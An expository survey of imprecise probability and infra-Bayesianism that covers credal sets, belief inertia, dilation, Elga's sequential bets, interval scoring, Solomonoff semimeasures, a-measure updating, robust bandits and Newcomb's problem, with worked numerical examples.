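Isaac Levi distinguished two reasons why an agent might fail to name a probability. The agent may have a precise credence that it can't introspect or report accurately, or it may have no single credence to report. Levi and Walley were both interested in the second case. The Ellsberg choices are also an example of it, because no hidden precise credence would produce them.

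Levi and Walley disagreed about what the members of the set are. Levi thought they were rival opinions that the agent regards as permissible, like the opinions of a divided committee, and that any of them may guide a choice. Walley started from the agent's betting prices. For him, the set summarizes the bets to which the agent is committed so far, and may be incomplete. An agent with a buying price of 20 cents for a bet might pay 25 if it thought longer.

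Levi also required the set to be convex, which can rule out judgments of independence. Suppose one distribution makes two events independent with probability 1/3 each, and another makes them independent with probability 2/3 each. Their equal mixture gives both events together a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. A convex set that contains both distributions therefore can't represent certainty that the events are independent. Lower expectations are the same with or without the mixtures, because adding mixtures to a set never changes its smallest or largest expected values.

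### Learning with a set

The standard update rule conditions every member of the set on the evidence and discards any member that gave the evidence probability zero. (Infra-Bayesianism uses a different rule, which keeps track of value from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.) Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and tells us that it isn't yellow. If b is a member's probability for blue, its new probability for red is

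(1/3) / (1/3 + b).

Since b runs from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red now runs from 1/3 to 1.

For repeated trials, Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996. A standard family of priors makes an agent behave as if it had already seen s imaginary trials, a fraction t of them successes. After n successes in N real trials, such an agent gives the next success a probability of (n + st)/(N + s). Walley's model fixes s and puts the priors for all values of t into the set. The probability of success then runs from

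n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

With 6 successes in 10 trials and s = 2, the interval is 6/12 to 8/12, or 0.50 to 0.67. With 600 successes in 1,000 trials, it is 0.599 to 0.601.

Walley wanted answers that don't depend on how we list the possibilities. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) restates the leading example. Someone draws marbles from a closed bag and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a uniform prior, the probability that a later draw will be red is 2/(6 + k), where k is the number of colors on the list. That is 0.25 if the list is "red" and "not red", and 0.20 if it has four colors. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 0.125 to 0.375 for any list.

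Someone still has to choose s. *Robust Inference of Trees* shows that several standard "uninformative" priors correspond to different values of s, from 0 up to the number of categories, and reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With s = 1, the interval after 6 successes in 10 trials would be 0.55 to 0.64. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that s = 2 makes learning too fast when some kind of event has never occurred, and argues for using a range of values.

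The trials are also exchangeable under every distribution in the set, so an agent who uses the set can never learn that a sequence alternates, and the same is true of an agent with a single exchangeable prior.

### Total ignorance never learns

The imprecise Dirichlet model allows learning because fixing s limits how much data it takes to shift any prior in the set. Without such a limit, learning stops. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and its credal set contains every prior over the two hypotheses. Its credence in the 70% coin is then the whole interval from 0 to 1. Ten heads in a row multiply every member's odds for the 70% coin by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. A member that started at 0.5 is now almost certain of the 70% coin, but a member that started at one in a million is only at 0.5%. Because some members started low enough to now be at any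 given credence strictly between 0 and 1, the interval is still 0 to 1, and more heads will not change it. This failure to learn is called belief inertia, and it remains even if we remove the members that started at exactly 0 or 1.

Walley accepted the result because he considered complete ignorance a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, goes further and suggests that an agent with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it at all, so even the interval from 0 to 1 misdescribes its state. Both replies avoid absurdity, but neither gives an ignorant agent a way to start learning.

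A practical remedy is to narrow the initial set. Ten heads raise the lower end of the credence to 0.98 if the initial range is 0.01 to 0.99, but only to 0.32 if it is 0.0001 to 0.9999. The lower end changes exactly as a single Bayesian's credence would from the same starting point, so choosing the set includes choosing its lowest initial credence.

Another remedy changes the update rule so that it also discards members that predicted the evidence badly. If we drop every member that gave the ten heads less than a tenth of the probability the best member gave them, the remaining credences all lie above 0.998. This works even when the agent starts from total ignorance, but the cutoff of a tenth is an additional choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the proposal needs more work.

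### Evidence that widens a belief

Conditioning can also make a sharp credence vague. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern use a two-coin example from the philosopher Roger White. One coin is fair and has heads and tails. The other is black on one side and grey on the other, and nobody knows its bias. Someone tosses both out of sight and reports only whether they "match", meaning heads with black or tails with grey.

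Take a member of the set that gives black a probability of b and treats the tosses as independent. If the coins match, its probability for heads becomes

0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b.

The set contains every b from 0 to 1, so the credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval. If the coins don't match, the new probability is 1 − b, which also covers the whole interval. This widening is called dilation. The agent knows in advance that its credence will dilate whichever report it receives, which conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle that present credences should agree with the credences one expects to have later.

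The best reply is to consider each member of the set separately. To someone who gives black a probability of 0.9, a match is good evidence for heads. It is irrelevant only to someone who gives black exactly 0.5, and the agent has no reason to adopt that number. Every member also satisfies Reflection, because the average of b and 1 − b is 0.5. The two possible intervals look the same but come from different sets, because the member that ends at 0.9 after a match would have ended at 0.1 without one. The problem also isn't peculiar to sets of distributions. Eva and Stern note that similar losses of opinion occur even in models that have no numerical credences, only judgments such as "I am at least as confident in this as in that".

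Dilation still affects decisions. Suppose the agent always chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, and can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays 1 dollar on heads. Before the report, the ticket has an expected profit of 10 cents under every distribution in the set. After the report, it has an expected loss of 40 cents under the worst one, so the agent doesn't buy it. Foreseeing this, the agent would pay up to 10 cents not to hear the report. A Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid such information.

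### Choosing when the members disagree

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares several rules for choosing with a credal set. Three of them matter most:

- *Best worst case* picks the option with the highest lower expectation.
- *E-admissibility* permits an option if at least one member of the set ranks it at least as high as every alternative.
- *Maximality* permits an option unless a single alternative is better according to every member.

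Suppose the probability of rain runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the agent can take one of four options, with payoffs in dollars.

| Option | Payoff if rain | Payoff if dry | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.8 | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Bet on dry | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Take 4 dollars | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Best worst case, maximality |
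| Take 1 dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Taking the 4 dollars has the highest minimum expected value, but it isn't the best option under any distribution in the set, because at every probability of rain one of the bets is worth at least 5 dollars. Maximality permits it because neither bet is better under every distribution. The bet on rain is worth only 2 dollars if the probability of rain is 0.2, and the bet on dry weather is worth only 2 dollars if it is 0.8. If the agent could choose between the bets by tossing a fair coin, that gamble would be worth 5 dollars at every probability of rain, and even maximality would exclude taking the 4 dollars.

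E-admissibility is Levi's rule, although he added further tests for options that pass it. Maximality fits Walley's prices, because it rejects an option only when the agent would pay to exchange it for another. Both rules can leave several options open, and when they do, the agent needs some other reason to choose among them.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no such rule is acceptable. An agent's credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8. It cares only about money, and it knows that two bets will come in quick succession:

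- Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 otherwise.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of 5 dollars, so refusing both is foolish whatever the agent thinks about rain. But the expected value of bet A ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars, and that of bet B from −7.50 to 10 dollars. An agent that applies E-admissibility or maximality to each bet separately may refuse A and then refuse B.

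Elga considers several repairs. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its interval, but then it would have precise betting odds, which removes the reason for avoiding precise credences. It could narrow its interval to fit its past actions, so that refusing A raises its credence in rain to at least 0.6. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make it more confident of rain. Or it could plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that once the agent has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered A, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to follow the plan.

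Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule of the best worst case escapes the argument. An agent that follows this rule and looks ahead knows that if it accepts A it will also accept B, since the pair pays 5 dollars for certain. It also knows that if it refuses A it will refuse B. It is therefore choosing between 5 dollars and nothing, so it accepts A. However, the same rule makes an agent pay to avoid information in the two-coin example.

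Chandler points out that, in general, the value of accepting A depends on what the agent will do about B, which Elga's original calculation left out. Some very permissive rules still fail a slightly weakened version of Elga's requirement. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that imprecise agents can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that a rule may permit refusing both bets without requiring it. The second claim is hard to accept for an agent who knows exactly what is coming. Elga's example is a good reason to evaluate whole sequences of choices, but it doesn't show that the beliefs behind them must be precise.

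### Are sets as arbitrary as priors?

Elga also supplied the standard example of evidence that supports no particular number. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Defenders of credal sets say that any single probability that the next object will be toothpaste would be arbitrary, and might propose the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Carr asks why the upper end should be 0.8 and not 0.80001. The evidence supports that exact boundary no better than it supports an exact probability.

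Making the boundary vague by giving less weight to distributions that fit the evidence poorly doesn't solve the problem. Carr points out that an agent can already have credences about which probabilities its evidence supports, and that the weights look just like those credences. Averaging the distributions by weight then produces a single probability, so using a set adds nothing. Carr proposes instead that the agent should keep a precise credence and be uncertain whether it is the rational one.

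The best reply follows Walley in treating the set as an incomplete list of commitments. An agent unsure whether its buying price should be 20 or 25 cents can announce 20 without making a commitment it might regret. A Bayesian unsure between credences of 0.20 and 0.25 has no such cautious choice, because raising the price at which it will sell also raises the price at which it must buy. Walley largely accepted the charge for sets meant to describe an agent's beliefs completely, and Carr is right about those sets. But Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise credence the agent should have about the toothpaste, so the proposal doesn't specify which prior to use.

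Some evidence suggests that intervals carry useful information. Lyon asked 350 people to give both a best guess and an interval for each of several questions. Giving more weight to people with narrower intervals made the group's combined probabilities more accurate than weighting everyone equally did.

### Scoring an interval

A good score for forecasts should give people a reason to report what they believe. The quadratic score penalizes a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. It is strictly proper: a forecaster with credence p minimizes their expected penalty only by announcing p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that no score that assigns a single number to each imprecise forecast can be strictly proper.

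Suppose we extend the quadratic score to the forecast "0 to 1" and give it the same penalty c whether or not the event happens. A precise forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 in either case. If c is above 0.25, announcing 0.5 is certain to bring a lower penalty than announcing the interval. If c is below 0.25, a forecaster with a precise credence of 0.5 will announce the interval to reduce the penalty. If c is exactly 0.25, the two forecasts always receive the same penalty.

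One reply, from Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler, is to settle for a weaker property than strict propriety. Another is to stop scoring forecasts with a single number. In the betting game, Skeptic can buy tickets at a forecaster's upper price and sell them at the lower one, and would discredit the intervals by getting rich. The forecast "0 to 1" always passes this test, so the width of the intervals also matters. Users of conformal prediction already judge their sets by both coverage and size. But two measures don't give a complete ranking, and someone has to decide how much extra width to accept for more protection against Skeptic.

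### The missing mass of a universal predictor

Solomonoff's mixture loses probability to programs that stop producing output, and AIXI plans with such a mixture. Wyeth and Hutter propose using credal sets to treat the lost probability as ignorance about what comes next. The usual interpretation treats it as the chance that the sequence ends or that the agent dies.

A simple example is the semimeasure ν that gives the empty string a value of 1 and every string of n ≥ 1 bits a value of 2^(−n−1). The strings 0 and 1 each get 1/4, so half the mass is missing at the first bit. Each later bit behaves like a fair coin flip, and no more mass is lost. If the missing mass is interpreted as the probability of death, there is a 50% chance that no bits will ever appear.

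On the ignorance reading, the missing half belongs somewhere among the infinite sequences, but ν doesn't say where. The core of ν is the set of all probability distributions p with

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

In the example, the core is a credal set containing the fair coin and distributions that give a first bit of 1 any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Its lower probability for a first bit of 1 is 1/4.

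To value a payoff f that is never negative, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral:

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upward.

The Choquet integral takes the value that ν gives to receiving at least b, for each level b, and adds up these values over all levels. Let f be 4 dollars if the first bit is 1 and 1 dollar if it is 0. Receiving at least 1 dollar is certain, so the levels up to 1 contribute 1. Receiving at least b dollars for b between 1 and 4 requires a first bit of 1, which ν gives 1/4, so these levels contribute 3 × 1/4. The total is 1.75 dollars. The worst distribution in the core, which puts all the missing mass on 0, also gives 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.75. For these semimeasures and any bounded payoff, the Choquet integral equals the lower expectation over the core.

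The two readings can recommend different actions. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 removes half the remaining mass before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If the loss means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which in this environment still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3 and is the better policy.

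If a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative, the two readings of lost mass give the same value, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. AIXI's standard value function is therefore already a worst-case expectation over a credal set. The readings differ when rewards can be negative. An agent that equates lost mass with death may then seek death to escape future losses, while a pessimistic agent expects the losses to continue.

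The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If programs can approximate both the semimeasure and a continuous, nonnegative utility function from below, then they can do the same for the Choquet value and for the highest value that any policy achieves. This can fail under the death reading, for instance when rewards may be negative. The advantage is modest, since the known method for approximating AIXI needs only a weaker kind of computability. Wyeth and Hutter also admit that ignorance of what comes next doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst.

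This approach still uses the universal prior. Every distribution in the core gives each string at least as much probability as the mixture does, so the mixture's regret bound also applies to it. But the weights and the amount of missing mass still depend on the choice of universal machine.

### Choosing a set

An agent that uses a set of priors instead of a single prior must still choose which priors to include. It can avoid this choice by including all of them, but then it never learns from evidence. To learn, it must exclude the priors that respond least to evidence, whether by fixing a value of s in the imprecise Dirichlet model, setting a minimum initial credence, or discarding priors whose predictions fall below a cutoff for accuracy.

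The same thing happens if we try to avoid choosing a universal machine. If we put the universal priors for all machines into one set, the forecast stays close to the full interval forever, because after any finite string of data some of the priors strongly favor a 0 as the next bit and others strongly favor a 1. If we instead admit only the machines that a reference machine can simulate with a translation program of at most 100 bits, the set is finite and its forecasts converge in the long run. But we still have to choose the reference machine and the 100-bit limit.

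A set of priors shows the agent how much its answer depends on the choice of prior. If the same action is best under every prior in the set, the agent doesn't need to settle which prior is right. Using a set doesn't help with unproved mathematics, because every member is an ordinary probability distribution and so already assigns probability 1 to every theorem.

A set of distributions gives an agent some protection when the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. If a coin is fair but a Bayesian considers only a 30% and a 70% chance of heads, it will swing between near certainty in each. An agent whose set contains every prior over the same two hypotheses forecasts heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. This interval includes the correct value, 0.5, and is still 0.3 to 0.7 after a million tosses.

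## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is complete

An agent with a credal set doesn't have to name a single probability, but it never learns if the set contains every prior, and it may pay to avoid hearing a report if it ranks options by their worst case. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, keeps the credal sets and the worst-case rule but changes how the agent updates. Its main aim is to let an agent learn without realizability, that is, when the world is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely.

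### Partial hypotheses

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible course of events. No agent can hold a correct hypothesis of this kind about a world that contains the agent itself and others just as complex. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a Bayesian can use "every second bit is 0" as a hypothesis only after adding probabilities for the remaining bits. Infra-Bayesianism needs no such probabilities and represents the hypothesis as the credal set of all distributions that make every second bit 0. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the other bits, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities, and it plans as if an adversary chose them.

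Suppose the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions were set by independent fair coin flips, and someone asks an agent one of the questions. The agent may bet on its answer, winning $1.20 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with the correct answers expects to gain 10 cents. But the questioner may know both correct answers and what the agent would say, and may pick a question the agent would get wrong whenever there is one. The agent then wins only if it would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4, so it loses 45 cents on average.

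A partial hypothesis can describe the coin flips and leave open how the questioner chooses. Betting then has a worst-case value of −45 cents, so the agent declines. A Bayesian could also decline after adding this questioner to its list of hypotheses, but the partial hypothesis covers every way of choosing a question.

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many partial hypotheses, with ordinary prior weights. It values a plan by averaging the worst cases:

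value of a plan = Σ wₕ × (lower expectation of its payoff under h).

Realizability then weakens to the assumption that some useful hypothesis on the list is true, even if it is incomplete. Incomplete hypotheses also help when a complete one requires too much computation. If an agent can't compute the probability of its evidence under some laws of physics, it can use a weaker hypothesis that follows from them, such as the conservation of energy. Kosoy had already proved a similar result for pure forecasting, where a single forecaster, given a countable list of such properties, makes predictions that come to agree with every property on the list that the data have.

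### A-measures

Conditioning each member of a credal set separately discards the information about how well each member predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave the evidence a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, the two still count equally afterwards.

We could keep this information by not rescaling the distributions to a total of 1, so that the first has a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.01. But worst-case reasoning then goes wrong in a new way. If every outcome pays 1 dollar, the calculated expected payoff is 50 cents under the first distribution and 1 cent under the second, so the worst case is 1 cent, although the agent is certain to get a dollar. The calculation leaves out the money the agent would have received if the evidence had been different, which is 50 cents under the first distribution and 99 cents under the second. Adding these amounts makes both values 1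 dollar again.

An a-measure, short for affine measure, keeps track of both the weight and the missing value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define it for finite problems as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. The a-measure gives a payoff f the value

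a(f) = λ × E_μ(f) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that satisfies some technical conditions and represents one state of belief. Its lower expectation of f is the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives to f. A credal set is the special case in which every scale factor is 1 and every offset is 0.

When the agent learns that an event L has happened, it changes each a-measure in two steps:

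1. It cuts μ down to the outcomes in L, without scaling it back up.
2. It adds to b the value that the agent's plan would have earned, under λμ, from the outcomes outside L.

The agent then shifts and rescales all the values together, so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect which option is best.

### An update by hand

White's two-coin example shows what the offset does. Someone tosses a fair coin and a black-and-grey one that lands black with unknown probability q, and reports whether they match (heads with black or tails with grey). The agent can keep its 40 cents or spend them on the ticket that pays 1 dollar on heads.

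Before the report, the agent can compare complete plans.

| Plan | Expected money, given q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never buy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Buy only after a match | 0.20 + 0.50q | 0.20 |
| Buy only after a mismatch | 0.70 − 0.50q | 0.20 |

The best plan is to buy regardless of the report. If the coins match, the agent's credence in heads dilates under ordinary conditioning, and the agent abandons this plan.

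With the new rule, the a-measure for each q keeps a weight of 0.5q on heads with black and 0.5(1 − q) on tails with grey. Its offset is the value of the mismatch that didn't happen. The agent would have bought a ticket there too, and would have won on heads with grey, so the offset is 0.5(1 − q). The two options are now worth

buying: 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.50,

keeping the money: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.70 − 0.50q.

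The second value falls to 0.20 when q is 1, so the agent buys the ticket, as it planned. If black is rare, buying after a match is a bad bet but buying after a mismatch is a good one. The offset preserves this hedge after the report rules out one of the two bets, so the agent has no reason to pay to avoid the report. Kosoy and Appel proved that their rule always agrees with the original plan, a property called dynamic consistency.

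A Bayesian agent has only one a-measure, and its offset adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore the offset. The rule then reduces to ordinary conditioning. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simple learning problems, where their agent with a single a-measure made the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

The rule also lets a completely ignorant agent act on what it has seen. Suppose an agent's credal set contains every prior over a 70% coin and a 30% coin. It sees ten tosses, then wins a dollar if it guesses the eleventh correctly. Its best plan is to guess whichever side came up more often and pick at random after a tie. This plan wins about 66% of the time with either coin. After ten heads, the scale factor is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, for the 70% coin and about 0.000006 for the other. Switching the guess to tails would lower the plan's expected winnings by about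 $0.011 with the 70% coin and raise them by about $0.000002 with the other. That would lower the worst-case value, so the agent guesses heads. Under ordinary conditioning, the agent would still rate heads and tails equally.

One drawback of this is that beliefs are no longer separate from goals, because the offset counts the value of a particular payoff under a particular plan. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals will end up with different infradistributions. An agent that has heard "match" also has to care about money it would have made after a mismatch. The justification is that its starting beliefs recommended the whole plan. This won't convince someone who sees no reason to stay committed to those beliefs, but the argument for conditioning that appeals to consistency over time relies on the same commitment.

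### Robust bandits

Dynamic consistency doesn't show that an agent's plans are good, so learning theorists also prove bounds on regret, often in a simple setting called a multi-armed bandit. In this setting, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it picked.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies partial hypotheses to this setting. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one district make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but they split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, depending on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can state the average number of trips and leave the split open. If the lights delay beach drivers by two minutes and cinema drivers by one, in the worst case everyone goes to the beach. The city has to learn how many trips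 people make on average, but it doesn't have to predict the split.

The two standard kinds of bandit don't fit this case. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change arbitrarily over time, but with infinitely many arms the theory requires similar arms to give similar rewards. That condition may not hold here, because drivers could change their habits abruptly when a red light becomes a second longer.

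Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use the newer name "robust bandits" and describe the game as follows. Before the first round, an adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. This hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that h* assigns to that arm.
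3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The guaranteed value of an arm is its lower expected reward under h*. If V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm, the regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − (expected total reward).

The benchmark is therefore a player who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. This benchmark is easier to match than the usual ones, as Kosoy acknowledges. For example, if a win is worth 1, arm 1 wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 wins with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, then V* is 0.4. A learner that always picks arm 2 has no regret even if arm 2 wins 40% of the time and arm 1 would have won 70%.

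Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses still compatible with the outcomes. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeatedly plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis. As long as the true hypothesis is still in the set, this value is at least the benchmark V*. If the rewards reach this value, the learner does at least as well as the benchmark. If they don't, the outcomes rule out a large part of the set. Over N rounds, the regret is at most of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. If the hypotheses are also separated by a clear enough gap, the total regret grows only logarithmically.

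These bounds require each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "there are 1,000 leisure trips a day on average". Inequalities such as "there are at least 1,000 trips" can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of them in D dimensions for which regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, and over a million rounds N^0.9 is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √N.

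### Learning in a reasonable time

Kosoy's bounds limit how many rounds the learner needs but not its computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this case the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. The set of solutions to these equations must also cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle, because the problem becomes harder when it only grazes the ball's edge.

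Their first method plays each arm in blocks of n rounds and keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible. It always plays the arm with the best worst case according to this estimate. The estimate starts out too narrow, so the learner is optimistic. At the end of a block there are two possibilities:

- The average outcome fits the estimate. Chance shifts an average of n outcomes by about 1/√n, so the block costs at most about 1/√n per round.
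- The average outcome doesn't fit. The block may have cost up to about n, but the learner widens its estimate to include what it saw. It can do this only about log n times before the estimate is wide enough.

The total regret is at most about n log n + T/√n. Setting the block length n to T^(2/3) makes this roughly T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds if we ignore constants and logarithms.

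The second method checks after each outcome, rather than at the end of a block, how far the average has strayed from the estimate. It switches arms once this gap could have caused a loss of λ. The regret is then about λ log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, the regret over a million rounds is about 1,000, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to the second. No learner can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have this lower bound.

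Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the natural shape when a hypothesis constrains the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations multiply together the unknown parameters, the arm and the outcome. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy with that knowledge but learning is still hard.

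Partial hypotheses remove the need for a complete model of the world, but they don't make learning efficient in general. The main alternative is agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to match the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that agnostic learning usually requires far too much data in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Robust bandits are much simpler than full reinforcement learning because the learner's choices have no lasting effect on its situation. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a wider class of problems, including some with lasting effects, but they didn't show that an efficient algorithm could achieve those bounds.

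### Newcomb's problem

The adversary in a robust bandit responds to the arm the learner picks. Some environments respond instead to the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. For example, drivers who know that a self-driving car is cautious may cut in front of it.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. According to causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because its choice can't change what is in the boxes and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. But agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million,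 far more than the $1,000 that agents who take both usually get.

An agent that learns the values of its actions from experience can get stuck on the worse choice. Suppose the opaque box holds either 10 dollars or nothing and the transparent one holds 1 dollar. The agent takes only the opaque box 90% of the time, at random. The predictor knows this and fills that box 90% of the time. On average, taking only the opaque box earns 9 dollars and taking both earns 10. The agent therefore learns to take both more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box less often. In the end the agent always takes both boxes and earns 1 dollar a round. James Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that agents of this kind can settle only on policies that look best given the predictions those policies cause.

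Aryal and colleagues gave the same payoffs to an infra-Bayesian agent that compares complete policies. Their predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. If the agent always takes one box, the predictor foresees this with probability α, and the agent earns 10α on average. If it always takes both, it earns 11 when the predictor is wrong and 1 when the predictor is right, which averages

11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α.

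One box is better if 10α > 11 − 10α, which means that α must be above 0.55. More generally, if the agent takes one box with probability p, it earns

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This is linear in p, so the best policy is one of the two extremes, except at α = 0.55, where every p earns 5.50 dollars. In simulations, the agent chose the better policy on both sides of this threshold.

However, the result reveals little about infra-Bayesian beliefs. Aryal and colleagues told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and each policy had a single expected reward with no worst case to consider. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same model would have done equally well.

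The original theory makes more use of the worst case. Kosoy and Appel wanted to describe a predictor using only environments that respond to actions. They list one environment for each possible prediction and add a fictitious infinite reward for any agent that proves the prediction wrong. They call this the Nirvana trick. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs become:

| Choice | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted | Worst case |
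|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Take both boxes | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

An adversary trying to minimize the agent's reward will never pick an environment where the predictor is wrong. The agent therefore plans as if the predictor were always right, and takes one box. Without the infinite rewards, the worst cases would be 0 for one box and 1 for both, and the agent would take both. Kosoy and Appel also describe a version with finite rewards, which covers fewer decision problems but fits better with the theory of learning.

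### Safe worlds and risky worlds

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent under Knightian uncertainty. In one test, the agent chose between two arms whose chances of winning were unknown and could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which has the better worst case. Compared with the best arm in the true environment, this loses at most 0.3 per round, when arm 2 is at 0.4 and arm 1 at 0.7. A Bayesian who is sure that arm 1 is better can lose 0.5 per round.

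The Bayesians in this test had extreme priors, each concentrated on a single pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues concede that a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also have chosen arm 2, since its average chance is 0.6 against 0.5 for arm 1. So the test shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can beat Bayesians with bad priors, but not that it can beat one with an ordinary prior. The infra-Bayesian agent would also stay with arm 2 however often arm 1 won. This is sensible if an adversary may be trying to trick it into switching, but it loses reward if arm 1 is simply better.

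A second test involved learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. One Bayesian agent started with a 99% credence that the world was risky, and another started with 1%.

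| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior for risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior for risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior for risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses picked at random according to their current credence, hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trapped arm without a prior for risk, but it did no better than the Bayesian with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

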